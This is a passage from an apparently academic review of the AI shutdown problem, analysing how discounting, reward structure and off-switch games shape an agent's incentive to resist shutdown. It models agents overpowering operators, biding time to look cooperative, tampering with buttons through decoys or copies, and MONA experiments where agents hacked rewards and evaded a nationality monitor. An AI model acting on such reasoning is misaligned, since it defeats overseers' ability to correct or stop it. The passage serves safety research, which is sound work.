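3. Suppose N is more than 1. Since shutdown is optimal, the off state's single reward must be at least N times the other state's reward, and so must be the larger of the two.
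4. Swap the two rewards. The agent can now collect the larger reward N times by staying on, or the smaller one once by shutting down, so it stays on.

Each state that passes the test in step 3 gives a different swap. If n states pass, then by Turner and Tadepalli's theorem at least n/(n+1) of the goals that fit the training favour staying on.

The discount factor decides which states pass. If the agent first reaches a state after m further steps and then returns every k steps, the discounted number of visits is

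N = γ^m + γ^(m+k) + γ^(m+2k) + … = γ^m/(1−γ^k)

This is more than 1 when γ^m + γ^k is more than 1.

| Further steps to reach the state (m) | Steps between visits (k) | γ must be above about |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.835 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.933 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.967 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.993 |

Suppose a new environment has four states that take 10 further steps to reach and 95 that take 100, and the agent can remain in any of them. At γ = 0.8, none of these states passes, so the theorem gives no bound. At γ = 0.9, the four nearer states pass, so at least 80% of the goals favour staying on. At γ = 0.99, all 99 states pass, so at least 99% of the goals do.

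Krakovna and Kramar hold γ fixed and vary only the rewards, but training may not determine γ either. Turner proves that if a goal rewards a single state and nothing is random, the best policy at every γ is to take the shortest route to that state and stay as close to it as possible. An agent that learned to reach a goal in such an environment would have behaved identically at γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99. We could not infer from its training behaviour which value it would use in a new situation, where the difference might determine whether it shuts down.

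### What the off state pays

In Turner and colleagues' model, the agent receives the off-state reward r_off on every step forever, so the termination payoff T is r_off/(1−γ). In Krakovna and Kramar's model, it receives that reward only once, so T is r_off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses the textbook model, in which the agent receives no reward for being off.

The choice changes how patience affects the share of reward functions that favour staying on. The table gives this share for a robot that can go either to the off state or to one room where it stays forever, with the two rewards drawn independently between 0 and 1.

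| γ | Off pays forever | Off pays once | Off pays nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 99.5% | 100% |

If the off state gives reward forever, patience raises the value of both options in the same proportion, and the share stays at one half. In that model, γ matters only when the alternatives to shutdown take longer to reach or give their rewards at different times. If the off state gives reward only once, patience raises the value of staying in the room but does not change the shutdown reward T, as with the parcel robot with T = 50, and the share becomes (1+γ)/2. If being off gives no reward, any positive reward is a reason to stay on. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) accordingly proves that an optimal agent resists shutdown whenever continuing is worth more than zero.

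Krakovna and Kramar's proof would fail if the off state gave its reward at every step after shutdown. The off state's discounted number of visits would then be 1/(1−γ), which no state that takes longer to reach can match at any γ below 1. Swapping the rewards would therefore no longer guarantee that the agent stays on.

The share also depends heavily on the assumption that rewards are never negative. If we draw the two rewards from between −1 and 1 instead, a room is as likely to give a negative reward at every step as a positive one. If the agent receives a single reward for being off, the share that favours staying on is then exactly one half at every γ, instead of 95% at γ = 0.9. Giving the agent a choice of rooms restores some of the effect of patience, because it can avoid the bad ones. With two rooms, the share rises from two thirds to three quarters as γ goes from 0 to 1.

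Which model fits a real system depends on what the system values. An agent might care about the state of the world long after it is switched off, which is closer to the model with permanent reward. A game-playing agent whose score stops at the end of the run is closer to the textbook model. The counting theorems give widely different figures for the two models, but no reason to prefer either.

### Are the goals equally likely?

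We can turn a share of goals into a probability only if we know how likely each goal is. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce any of the goals that fit it. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad argues that this assumption is badly wrong for systems that learn general concepts.

A person who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes won't steal an unattended albino snake the first time they see one, however many ways of misbehaving there are. The equal-probability assumption implies instead that each extra bad option, such as killing the snake or frightening children with it, makes the person less likely to walk away. Thorstad thinks current AI systems generalize as this person does, learning what theft is and applying the concept in new cases. An agent that learned to honour shutdown requests in training could recognize a new one.

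*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* raises a related objection to Turner and colleagues. An agent acts on the values it has, even if most shuffles of those values would make it act differently. The shuffles would matter if a small change in training could easily have produced them. Thorstad gives the example of someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. A different upbringing probably wouldn't have swapped those two values.

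Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how we describe the off state. We could replace it with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it only counts sheep and can move between any two states in one step. If Dreamland has 98 states and there are two rooms outside, an average-reward agent prefers Dreamland for 98% of the shuffles of distinct rewards. Since the network contains a copy of everything available elsewhere, a majority favours it at every γ if it is large enough, however patient the agent is. Defenders of the theorem could accept this, in which case designers could remove the danger by offering agents a Dreamland. Or they could reply that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally. But then we can't infer much from the number of states, either here or in the original argument.

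Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that the count leaves this information out. They also say their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. The theorems describe what an environment rewards, and predicting what training will produce requires a further argument.

The argument doesn't need goals to be exactly equally probable, which is the best reply to the objection about that assumption. Suppose training makes each goal that favours shutdown at most c times as likely as any of its swapped versions. With n usable states, the odds of staying on are then still at least n to c. If n = 99 and c = 10, the probability of staying on is at least about 91%. The more patient the agent is, the more strongly training must favour shutdown to make it likely. In the example with nearer and more distant states, even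 odds would require a factor of at least 4 at γ = 0.9 and at least 99 at γ = 0.99.

This reply weakens the assumption but doesn't answer Thorstad's main point. If an agent has learned to honour shutdown requests, c might be in the thousands, and adding rooms would barely change its behaviour. But c might be close to 1 if training hardly covered shutdown, and Thorstad allows that current training may include little experience of shutdown requests or catastrophic risks. The size of c is an empirical question, and neither side has measured it.

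Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, identify conditions under which an agent's tendency to shut down carries over to similar environments. They assume that in one environment, every policy within some margin of optimal shuts down in fewer than N steps on average. They prove that in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within half that margin shuts down in fewer than N + 1 steps, provided that it doesn't "play dead". An agent plays dead if it enters a state that looks almost exactly like the off state but that it can leave. Adding such a state can change the environment by an arbitrarily small amount and still produce an agent that never shuts down.

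This supports Thorstad's view that similarity to familiar cases matters, and also shows how a near-copy of shutdown could undermine it. Gunter and colleagues mention heavy discounting as one reason an agent's known goal might favour shutdown. Their theorem could then imply the same behaviour in a nearby environment, whereas Krakovna and Kramar's theorem applies when the agent enters entirely new states.

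### Arguments that do not count goals

Thorstad also objects that avoiding shutdown is very different from disempowering humanity. An agent could keep its options open to help people or save the whales. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whose work Thorstad discusses, also finds that agents may tend to preserve options, but he argues that disempowering humans might remove options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

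*The Veto Variable* (2026) accepts Gallow's finding that randomly chosen desires produce only biases towards certain choices, but bases its own argument on what each goal requires. If a goal needs the agent to run for some time, shutdown before then makes that goal harder to achieve, however many other goals there are. This argument needs neither the shuffles nor the equal-probability assumption, but it applies only for as long as the goal needs the agent to run, so an agent with a ten-step task has no such reason to stay on at step eleven.

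The argument also doesn't establish how strongly an agent would prefer to stay on. Suppose a task gives its only reward on completion after 100 steps, and being off gives none. To finish the task, an agent with γ = 0.9 would give up almost no immediate reward, while one with γ = 0.99 would give up over a third of the final reward's value. Any count of goals that favour staying on treats these two cases the same.

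*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) takes the agent's reward as given instead of counting goals. Its agent earns r per step, faces a shutdown hazard of p, and can permanently remove the hazard at a fixed cost. If removing the hazard is worthwhile at all, it is best to do so immediately, because waiting exposes the agent to more risk. Whether it is worthwhile depends on γ and on the cost, which a count of goals doesn't measure.

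## How much a patient agent will pay to control its shutdown

Counting goals suggests how often agents would favour staying on, but not how much they would give up to do so. Thornley proves a theorem about how much agents would give up. It doesn't assume a particular reward function or any discount factor, only that the agent's preferences meet certain conditions, including patience.

### Why a useful agent cares when it shuts down

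Thornley's First Theorem implies that an agent that cares whether its shutdown button is pressed will act on that preference. His Second Theorem gives a reason to expect useful agents to care about this.

Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts. It can have a short life or a long one, and it can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when lives are equally long. Now suppose it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short life and 2 in a long one. Since it prefers 4 facts in a short life to 3, it must also prefer 4 in a short life to 2 in a long one. By the same reasoning, it can be indifferent between any given short life and at most one long life. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, so the agent is indifferent in at most 6 of them. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one life to the other and has a reason to influence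 the shutdown button.

A real agent's preferences would be less tidy, but Thornley's point holds as long as the agent has many preferences between lives of the same length. It will then also have many preferences between lives of different lengths.

### The premises of the Third Theorem

Influencing a button usually takes time, energy or computing power, which the Third Theorem takes into account and the first two don't. Thornley uses a number, called utility, to represent how well the agent achieves its goals at each step, and makes five assumptions.

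- *Option Set Independence.* The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available. If it prefers working to being off when those are its only options, it still does when someone adds a third.
- *Pareto Indifference.* The agent is indifferent between two lifetimes that have the same utility at every step and end at the same step. This lets us write a lifetime as a list of numbers.
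- *Completeness.* Given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent, in which case the slightest improvement to either would settle the choice.
- *Transitivity.* If the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- *Patience.* The agent will give up some utility at one step for a larger amount later, and will turn down extra utility at one step if it costs enough later.

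Naming four lifetimes makes patience easier to state. The lifetimes differ at an earlier step and a later one, and in the lifetime called Stop, the agent also loses everything after the later step.

| Lifetime | Utility at the earlier step | At the later step |
|---|---|---|
| Save | i − e | j + ke |
| Continue | i | j |
| Borrow | i + e | j − le |
| Stop | i | Shutdown |

A patient agent prefers Save to Continue, and Continue to Borrow. With Save, the agent gives up an amount of utility e early on, and with Borrow it gains e early on. The rates at which later utility compensates for this early loss or gain are k and l. A more patient agent accepts lower rates.

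### The proof

By Completeness, the agent must prefer Continue to Stop, prefer Stop to Continue, or be indifferent.

1. *It prefers Continue to Stop.* It also prefers Save to Continue, so by Transitivity it prefers Save to Stop. It would accept e less at the earlier step in order to be running at the later one.
2. *It prefers Stop to Continue.* It also prefers Continue to Borrow, so it prefers Stop to Borrow. Borrow would give it e more at the earlier step, and it gives that up in order to be off at the later one.
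3. *It is indifferent.* Save is better than Continue, which ties with Stop, so it prefers Save to Stop. Stop ties with Continue, which is better than Borrow, so it also prefers Stop to Borrow. It would sacrifice utility to prevent shutdown in one situation and to cause it in another.

A designer therefore can't avoid the result by setting the payoffs so that the agent is indifferent between one long life and one short one, because the agent stops being indifferent as soon as the prospects improve or worsen.

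The theorem, however, shows only that a patient agent will make sacrifices when they secure both survival and a large enough later gain. Under Save, unlike Stop, the agent stays on and also has a better later step than Continue would have given it. An agent that is exactly indifferent between Continue and Stop would sacrifice nothing to swap one for the other. To work out how much an agent would sacrifice for survival alone, we need to know how much it values the rest of its life, and discounting gives us that value.

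### Fifty facts now or 101 facts next

For example, Thornley argues that a minimally useful fact-finding agent should prefer finding 101 facts at step 2 to finding 50 at step 1. Suppose it also doesn't care whether it shuts down immediately or after a step in which it finds nothing. Then it would rather find no facts at step 1 and 101 at step 2 than find 50 at step 1 and shut down before step 2. If preventing the button from being pressed takes effort that would otherwise have found 50 facts, the agent makes that effort.

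Under constant discounting, the agent makes this trade if 101γ is more than 50, so γ must exceed about 0.495. An agent at that threshold is very impatient by the standards of reinforcement learning. At γ = 0.9, it would give up as many as 90 facts. These results depend on the assumption about the empty step, which makes being off worth 0. If being off were worth 50, the agent would have a reason to shut down sooner, and the threshold would rise to about 0.61.

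An agent with discount factor γ will give up immediate reward worth up to γ^d times a gain that lies d steps away. The gain from avoiding shutdown is the value of staying on minus the termination payoff T. If that difference is negative, the agent will give up as much as γ^d times its absolute value to bring shutdown about.

Thornley thinks an agent also needs some patience to be useful. Each action starts a new step, so an agent that never gave up anything at one step to benefit at a later one would seem to us to be "flailing wildly". That makes impatience an awkward remedy, though Thornley considers it promising.

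### The price of removing a hazard

An agent often doesn't know when its operators will shut it down, only that they might. Suppose it earns 1 per step, being off is worth 0, and there is a hazard of p after each step. Each further step then multiplies the weight of reward by γ(1−p), so staying exposed to the hazard is worth

1/(1−γ(1−p))

An agent with no hazard values its future at 1/(1−γ). The difference is the most it would pay to remove the hazard permanently:

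1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−p)) = γp/[(1−γ)(1−γ(1−p))]

| γ | Hazard of 0.1% | Hazard of 1% | Hazard of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.8 | 4.7 |
| 0.99 | 9 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 909 | 990 |

If the chance of shutdown at each step, p, is 1%, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.999 makes an agent willing to give up about 1,100 times as much reward to control its shutdown. This is partly because a patient agent values its whole future more, but the share of that value at risk also grows, from 8% to 91%. The share is close to half when the average time to shutdown, 1/p, is about the same as the effective horizon.

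An impatient agent gains much more from removing a shutdown hazard than from cancelling a scheduled shutdown with the same average delay. A 1% hazard per step gives an average life of 100 steps. At γ = 0.9, removing that hazard is worth 0.8 units to the agent, whereas cancelling a shutdown scheduled for 100 steps from now is worth 0.0003. The difference arises because the hazard could end the agent's life after the next step, well within its horizon. Operators who want an impatient agent to leave the switch alone would therefore do better to schedule shutdowns far in advance than to make them random with the same average delay.

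If being off is worth T, the most an agent would give up to remove a shutdown hazard is the share at risk multiplied by the difference between the value of staying on and T. With T = 50 and a 1% hazard, an agent with γ = 0.99 would give up about 25 units to remove the hazard. An agent with γ = 0.9 would give up to 3.3 units to keep the hazard if it had no other way to switch itself off.

### When confrontation pays

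*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* uses these values to ask when an agent would overpower its operators. Confronting them removes the hazard for good, but it has a one-time cost of C and also uses up a step, in which the agent earns nothing. With r = 1, the agent confronts if

C < γ/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−p))

The right-hand side is the value of removing the hazard, minus 1 for the lost step. At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, the agent confronts if the penalty for doing so is below 48.75. At γ = 0.9 and p = 0.1, the limit is about 3.7.

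If C is 0, the agent confronts when removing the hazard is worth more than one step's reward. For a 1% hazard, this happens once γ exceeds about 0.91. The model's formula for this threshold, (1−√p)/(1−p), simplifies to 1/(1+√p), which corresponds to an effective horizon of 1 + 1/√p steps. An agent that expects to run for 100 steps before shutdown therefore confronts if its horizon is longer than 11 steps, and one that expects to run for 10,000 steps confronts if its horizon is longer than 101. Below γ = 0.5, the agent doesn't confront at any hazard.

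These thresholds depend on several strong assumptions.

The model assumes that confrontation always succeeds. Suppose instead that it can fail, and that failure leads to permanent shutdown. With a 1% hazard and C = 0, the agent confronts only if its chance of success is at least 88% at γ = 0.95, 51% at γ = 0.99 and 9% at γ = 0.999. Assuming certain success therefore overstates the danger from an impatient agent, but a very patient agent would confront even when it would probably fail.

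If nothing changes over time, the agent either confronts immediately or never does, but the paper acknowledges that this fails if waiting makes success more likely. For example, an agent with γ = 0.99, a 1% hazard and a 60% chance of success now will wait for up to 71 steps if waiting would raise that chance to 90%. During that time, it would look just like an agent that never intended to confront anyone.

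The calculation assumes that being off is worth 0, which makes 48.75 the most the agent would give up to confront at γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01. If being off were worth 50, that limit would fall to about 24. If it were worth 100, the agent wouldn't confront even if it had to give up nothing.

The shutdown hazard may depend on how the agent behaves, although the model treats it as fixed. If operators switch off only agents that misbehave, a well-behaved agent faces almost no hazard and has little to gain from a confrontation. Operators who become suspicious may raise the hazard, which gives the agent more to gain. At γ = 0.99, an agent with a confrontation cost of 20 cooperates under a 0.1% hazard but confronts its operators under a 10% hazard.

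The paper recognizes this feedback but holds the agent's incentive fixed when it adds the operators as a second player. The operators can trust the agent or shut it down first. If the agent gains from confrontation, trust isn't stable, because operators who expect an attack do better to shut the agent down first. The paper wrongly extends this conclusion to an agent that neither gains nor loses from confrontation. Such an agent has no reason to abandon cooperation, so trust and cooperation are still an equilibrium, although a small change in the payoffs could destroy it.

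### Could training make an agent averse to tampering?

In the confrontation model, an aligned agent is one whose C is so large that it never gains from confrontation. The difficulty is then making C large enough. With a 1% hazard, if aversion to confrontation is the only component of C, it must be worth more than about 49 units at γ = 0.99 and 908 at γ = 0.999. It is unclear whether developers could train in an aversion that strong.

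Thornley doubts that developers could be confident they had made an agent averse to manipulating its shutdown button in general. Suppose they train an agent in an environment where it can block a person's way to the button, and give it less reward whenever it does. Eventually it stops. It may have become averse to all tampering, or only to standing in someone's way. In the second case, it could still mislead its operators, threaten them, build a decoy button, get another agent to block the real one, or make copies of itself that ignore the button. Developers could train against each of these and end up with an agent that has only a list of specific aversions. This outcome is more likely because no simple formula defines button manipulation. According to the Third Theorem, a patient agent may also be willing to give up a lot to find a method that isn't on the list.

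Even a general aversion might be too weak. It could outweigh everything the agent stands to gain in training, then fail in deployment when the agent finds a far larger opportunity than any before. A patient agent would treat the aversion as one more disadvantage to weigh against a large future gain.

One response is to give shutdown instructions lexical priority, as Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) propose in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. The agent first compares its options by whether they obey the instruction, and considers its task only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match. No amount of task reward can then make the agent prefer to disobey, whatever the value of γ.

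Giving obedience lexical priority addresses the strength of the agent's preference but not its generality, since the agent must still recognize a decoy button as a way of disobeying. Benavoli and colleagues also note that the required preference depends on whether the person has asked for shutdown, which makes it hard to learn from data. Lexical priority can also lead to extreme choices. If obedience is uncertain, the agent would give up any amount of task reward for a tiny increase in the chance that it obeys, just as an average-reward agent would give up any one-off amount of reward for a tiny increase in its chance of never being shut down.

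Thorstad responds to the worry about training by arguing that developers need to instil a specific aversion to tampering only if the agent would otherwise be disposed to cause a catastrophe and ignore pleas to stop. An agent can be far from perfectly aligned without having that disposition, just as Thorstad's dog sometimes disobeys but would never eat its owner. This is a good reply where the stakes are catastrophic, since even moderate concern for people would give the agent a strong reason not to resist. It is less reassuring about ordinary shutdowns, where little is at stake for anyone except the agent.

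### A shutdown request as evidence

Thorstad objects that the First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to do anything, and a request can change what an agent prefers. For example, a dog that has picked up something disgusting would rather eat it if nobody says anything, but drops it when its owner asks. Thorstad adds an earlier step in which a person may request shutdown, and the agent updates its beliefs before it decides what to do about the button.

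If the request persuades the agent that carrying on is dangerous, the agent may prefer to be off even if it has no aversion to tampering as such. Suppose the agent earns 1 unit per step, but carrying on might cause a disaster 100 steps from now, with a one-off loss of 10,000 units. At γ = 0.9, even a certain disaster wouldn't persuade the agent to shut down, because the discounted loss is only 0.27 units. At γ = 0.99, the agent shuts down if it thinks the chance of disaster is above 2.7%. At γ = 0.999, the chance must be above 11%. The agent at γ = 0.999 gives the disaster more weight than the one at γ = 0.99, but it also has ten times as much ordinary reward to lose by shutting down. Patience can therefore make a request more or less persuasive, depending on how the disaster compares with the rest of the agent's future.

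*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a formal model of the idea that a request carries information. A robot wants whatever a person wants but isn't sure what that is. It has a plan whose value to the person, U, may be positive or negative. The robot can carry out the plan without asking, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

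If the person knows U and chooses rationally, she switches the robot off exactly when U is negative. The robot then loses nothing by waiting, because she stops only the plans that it would itself want to stop. Compared with its best alternative, it gains the smaller of two amounts:

- the chance that U is positive, times its average value when positive;
- the chance that U is negative, times its average size when negative.

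Waiting is strictly better whenever there is some chance that the human will agree and some chance that she will refuse. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from Stuart Russell. A robot, Rob, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking without asking is therefore worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice agrees, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average. A refusal is worth 0, so asking is worth 18 on average.

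The button press has to depend on what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if it came at random, the robot would do at least as well choosing for itself. The hazard calculation above treats shutdown as random in this way. An agent that treats its operators' decisions as a fixed 1% hazard learns nothing from them and has good reason to remove the hazard.

The game has no time steps, but we can add a delay. If Alice takes one step to answer and Rob discounts the result, he asks only if 18γ is more than 10, which requires γ above about 0.56. If she takes ten steps, γ must be above about 0.94. An impatient robot might therefore bypass its overseer to avoid waiting for an answer, so patience here has the opposite effect from the one in the Third Theorem.

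### When the robot stops listening

People make mistakes, and the case for waiting weakens when they do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They model a person who errs more often when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

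σ² × S − |μ| × P

S is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to approve as U rises, and P is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is more uncertain and when the person's approval closely follows the value of the plan. It has less reason to wait when it is strongly confident that the plan is good or bad.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. Benavoli and colleagues object that this version models an irrational person as someone who tries to make things worse. They use more realistic models, in which people have limited ability to choose well, and still conclude that the robot must represent its own uncertainty to stay under supervision.

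But designers can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that uncertainty beyond what the evidence supports makes the robot less useful, and the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that the switch is the robot's only source of information in their model. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, get the information there and then decide for itself.

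Neth shows that a small chance of human error can overturn the result. Suppose Rob now thinks the hotel's value to Alice lies between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects what she wants. If the chance that it doesn't is more than about 1.2%, Rob does better to book without asking. The error might come from a bad phone line or from Alice deceiving herself.

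At an error rate of 2%, a refusal would convince Rob that there was an 84% chance that Alice really disliked the hotel. He would still override her and book it, because the average loss if she dislikes it is only 5 and the average gain if she likes it is 45. Booking after a refusal is therefore worth about 2.8, even though Rob has learned from her answer. Neth's example separates valuing information from deferring to the person who provides it, which the original game treats as the same thing.

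This also limits what Thorstad's argument can establish. A request may be strong evidence for shutting down and still not persuade an agent that expects a great deal from carrying on. A patient agent will expect more than an impatient one from a plan whose rewards arrive over many steps. It will also be more willing to use other sources of information. If Alice answers at once but errs 1% of the time, and Rob could find out for certain himself, he would take one step to do so at γ = 0.99 and up to ten at γ = 0.999.

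Neth also questions whether agents will always want to learn. The standard proof that free information never hurts assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and a sophisticated agent may realize that its updating could go wrong. Agents that give special weight to the worst case can also prefer not to learn, because evidence might mislead them.

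Neth allows that a robot might still defer to its overseers most of the time. He disputes the claim that uncertainty about human preferences guarantees deference. Proving that claim requires strong assumptions, which real agents may not satisfy. Under weaker assumptions, whether the robot defers depends on its initial beliefs about what people want, which are probably as hard to specify correctly as a reward function. Even rare failures could matter a great deal if the robot's actions are irreversible. In another example Neth borrows from Russell, a robot has a plan to stop climate change that would turn the sky permanently orange. If the robot is confident enough in the plan and suspects that people might answer wrongly, it may go ahead without asking.

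## Making agents impatient on purpose

A patient agent will give up more to control its shutdown than an impatient one, so a designer might try to make the agent impatient. Thornley suggests, for example, rewarding an agent more for facts it discovers early than for facts it discovers late. This approach works only if tampering with the shutdown button always requires the agent to give up more than it is willing to. A designer can lower the discount factor γ to reduce how much the agent is willing to give up, and guard the button so that tampering requires a larger sacrifice.

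The word "always" makes this condition hard to meet. Suppose an agent works on a project for 20 steps, losing 1 unit at each step, and then receives 100 units. Being off is worth 0. The table shows the most the agent would give up to avoid immediate shutdown at three stages of the project.

| Steps of work left | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.4 | 64 |
| 10 | 28 | 81 |
| 1 | 89 | 98 |

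Impatience makes a large difference at the start of the project but little near the end. Lowering γ further doesn't help, because an agent with γ below about 0.88 would never start the project. Any agent patient enough to start it would give up at least 87 units to protect it one step before the end. A guard on the button that deters the agent early could therefore fail when the reward is close.

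The designer could instead give the agent 5 units for each step of work. Even an agent with γ = 0 would then do the work, because it gains 4 units immediately, and an agent with γ = 0.5 would never give up more than 8 units to keep going. But someone would have to judge whether each step was real progress.

### Agents that count only the current step

If preventing a later shutdown reduces a myopic agent's (γ = 0) immediate reward by 0.01 units, the agent leaves the switch alone, however much reward it could have earned by staying on. If prevention doesn't change its immediate reward, the agent is indifferent and might tamper by chance, so the designer should attach a small penalty to touching the switch.

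A myopic agent may still disobey when someone presses the shutdown button. If shutting down takes one step and earns nothing, while ignoring the command and carrying on earns 1, the agent ignores the command. A penalty of just over 1 for doing so would change its choice. For an agent with γ = 0.99, the penalty would have to exceed 100 if ignoring the command once let it run forever, earning 1 per step.

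A myopic agent will also press its own button if that brings an immediate reward. Myopia therefore helps mainly when tampering reduces the agent's reward now and increases it later.

### Episode limits

Limiting an agent to one episode is different from setting γ to 0. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) describes a theoretical agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), that maximizes only the reward from the current episode. It works in a closed room with a human operator, and the episode ends when the operator leaves. BoMAI can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then its reward is fixed, so it has nothing to gain from power outside the room.

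BoMAI can still plan ahead to the last step of the episode. Suppose such an agent doesn't discount and earns 1 unit of reward per step in a 100-step episode. To avoid immediate shutdown, it would give up as much as 100 units at the start and 10 units with ten steps left. It would give up nothing to prevent a shutdown after the episode. An agent with γ = 0.99 and no episode limit would give up as much as 100 units at every step, while an agent with γ = 0 would never give up more than the 1 unit it could earn on the current step. Even with an episode limit, the off switch therefore still needs protection during the episode.

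*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) adds that BoMAI must believe that outside power is useless to it. Its world model becomes accurate along the path it actually follows, so it should eventually believe this, but it might not at first. The algorithm also needs far more computation than a real computer can provide.

A time limit also has to end the agent's interest in what happens after the limit. If the agent still wants to stay off then, it has the same reason as a shutdown-seeking agent to prevent a restart.

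### Letting an overseer look ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a way to train agents with γ = 0 for tasks that need foresight. At each step, the agent maximizes the sum of a reward for the immediate result and an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, MONA does not give early actions credit for rewards that arrive later.

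The Google DeepMind researchers designed MONA to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward through a series of actions that its designers would not want. Disabling an off switch to earn reward later has the same structure. The researchers proved that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, though it still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval of its current action.

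One of the three experiments closely resembles the shutdown problem. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. It earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent is meant to push in only one. But it can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, which amounts to disabling the mechanism that would stop it.

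Agents that planned over longer windows learned to block the camera. The MONA agent, which looked only one step ahead, pushed in one box as intended. Neural networks gave similar results, averaged over ten runs for each method. An agent that initially always blocked the camera stopped doing so after MONA training.

In this experiment, the approval came from the values of a policy that always pushed in one box. When Farquhar and colleagues removed these values or added random errors to them, the agents needed a longer window to do the task well. In another version, the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera. When it needed more boxes, it could have a longer window without learning to do so.

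The other two experiments used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash on tasks with two steps.

- *Writing code.* The model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a solution, which earned reward for passing them. Its tests earned reward for being correct, even if they covered very little. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was typically writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent earned less of the reward used in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.
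- *Reviewing loans.* The model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and the applicant's finances did so 70% of the time. With a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the best average without using nationality was 0.4. The MONA agent scored about that much. The ordinary agent scored higher by writing more negative summaries for one nationality, and it almost never triggered the monitor that checked for mentions of nationality.

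The benefit depends on where the approval comes from. In another loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decisions that a separate, fixed model made from the agent's summaries. The agent learned to influence that model through the tone of its summaries, and nationality again affected the decisions. The researchers conclude that approval should reflect whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not how it turns out.

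They also proved that if approval equals the true long-run value of each action, the myopic agent behaves optimally under the original reward. If that reward favours staying on, the agent will resist shutdown just as a patient agent would. Setting γ to 0 therefore makes the agent safer only if the overseer doesn't approve of resisting shutdown. The corrigibility transformation also combines a myopic agent with a far-sighted reward.

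These experiments varied the length of the planning window, not the discount factor. An agent with a window of M steps ignores rewards beyond it, whereas an agent with any γ above 0 gives some weight to rewards at every later step. A longer window does not always improve planning. In one small example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total, and one that looks two steps ahead loses 91. A myopic agent might also take the first step of a harmful plan by accident, because that step brings immediate reward.

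### How long is a step?

Because γ applies per step, a designer who wants an impatient agent must also control how long its steps last. At γ = 0.99, the weight of a reward halves in about 69 steps, which might be 69 seconds or 69 days. If engineers speed up an agent from one action per minute to one per second and leave γ alone, its patience measured in clock time falls by a factor of 60. To keep it the same, they would have to raise γ to about 0.99983.

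Steps can also vary in length. A language-model agent might send a message in one step and start a program that runs for a week in the next. If the program's reward arrives before the agent acts again, even an agent with γ = 0 takes the whole week into account. It could disable its off switch on Monday to get a reward on Friday, because both days fall within the same step.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest natural units for a step, such as one turn of dialogue or one request to a website. They advise designers to make each step far too small to do unacceptable damage on its own. For a highly capable system, that might require very small steps, and designers may not know how small.

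### Plans that reverse

Hyperbolic discounting replaces the constant factor γ with a weight such as 1/(1+t) for a reward t steps away. This weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly. An agent that discounts this way can change its mind about shutdown even if it learns nothing new.

Suppose an agent that resists shutdown gains 5 units at once and loses 8 units three steps later. At the time of the choice, resisting is worth 5 − 8/4 = 3, so the agent resists. Ten steps earlier, resisting was worth 5/11 − 8/14, or about −0.12, so the agent planned to comply. Its preference switches when the choice is four steps away. Operators who asked about its plans ten steps ahead could get an honest answer that turned out to be wrong.

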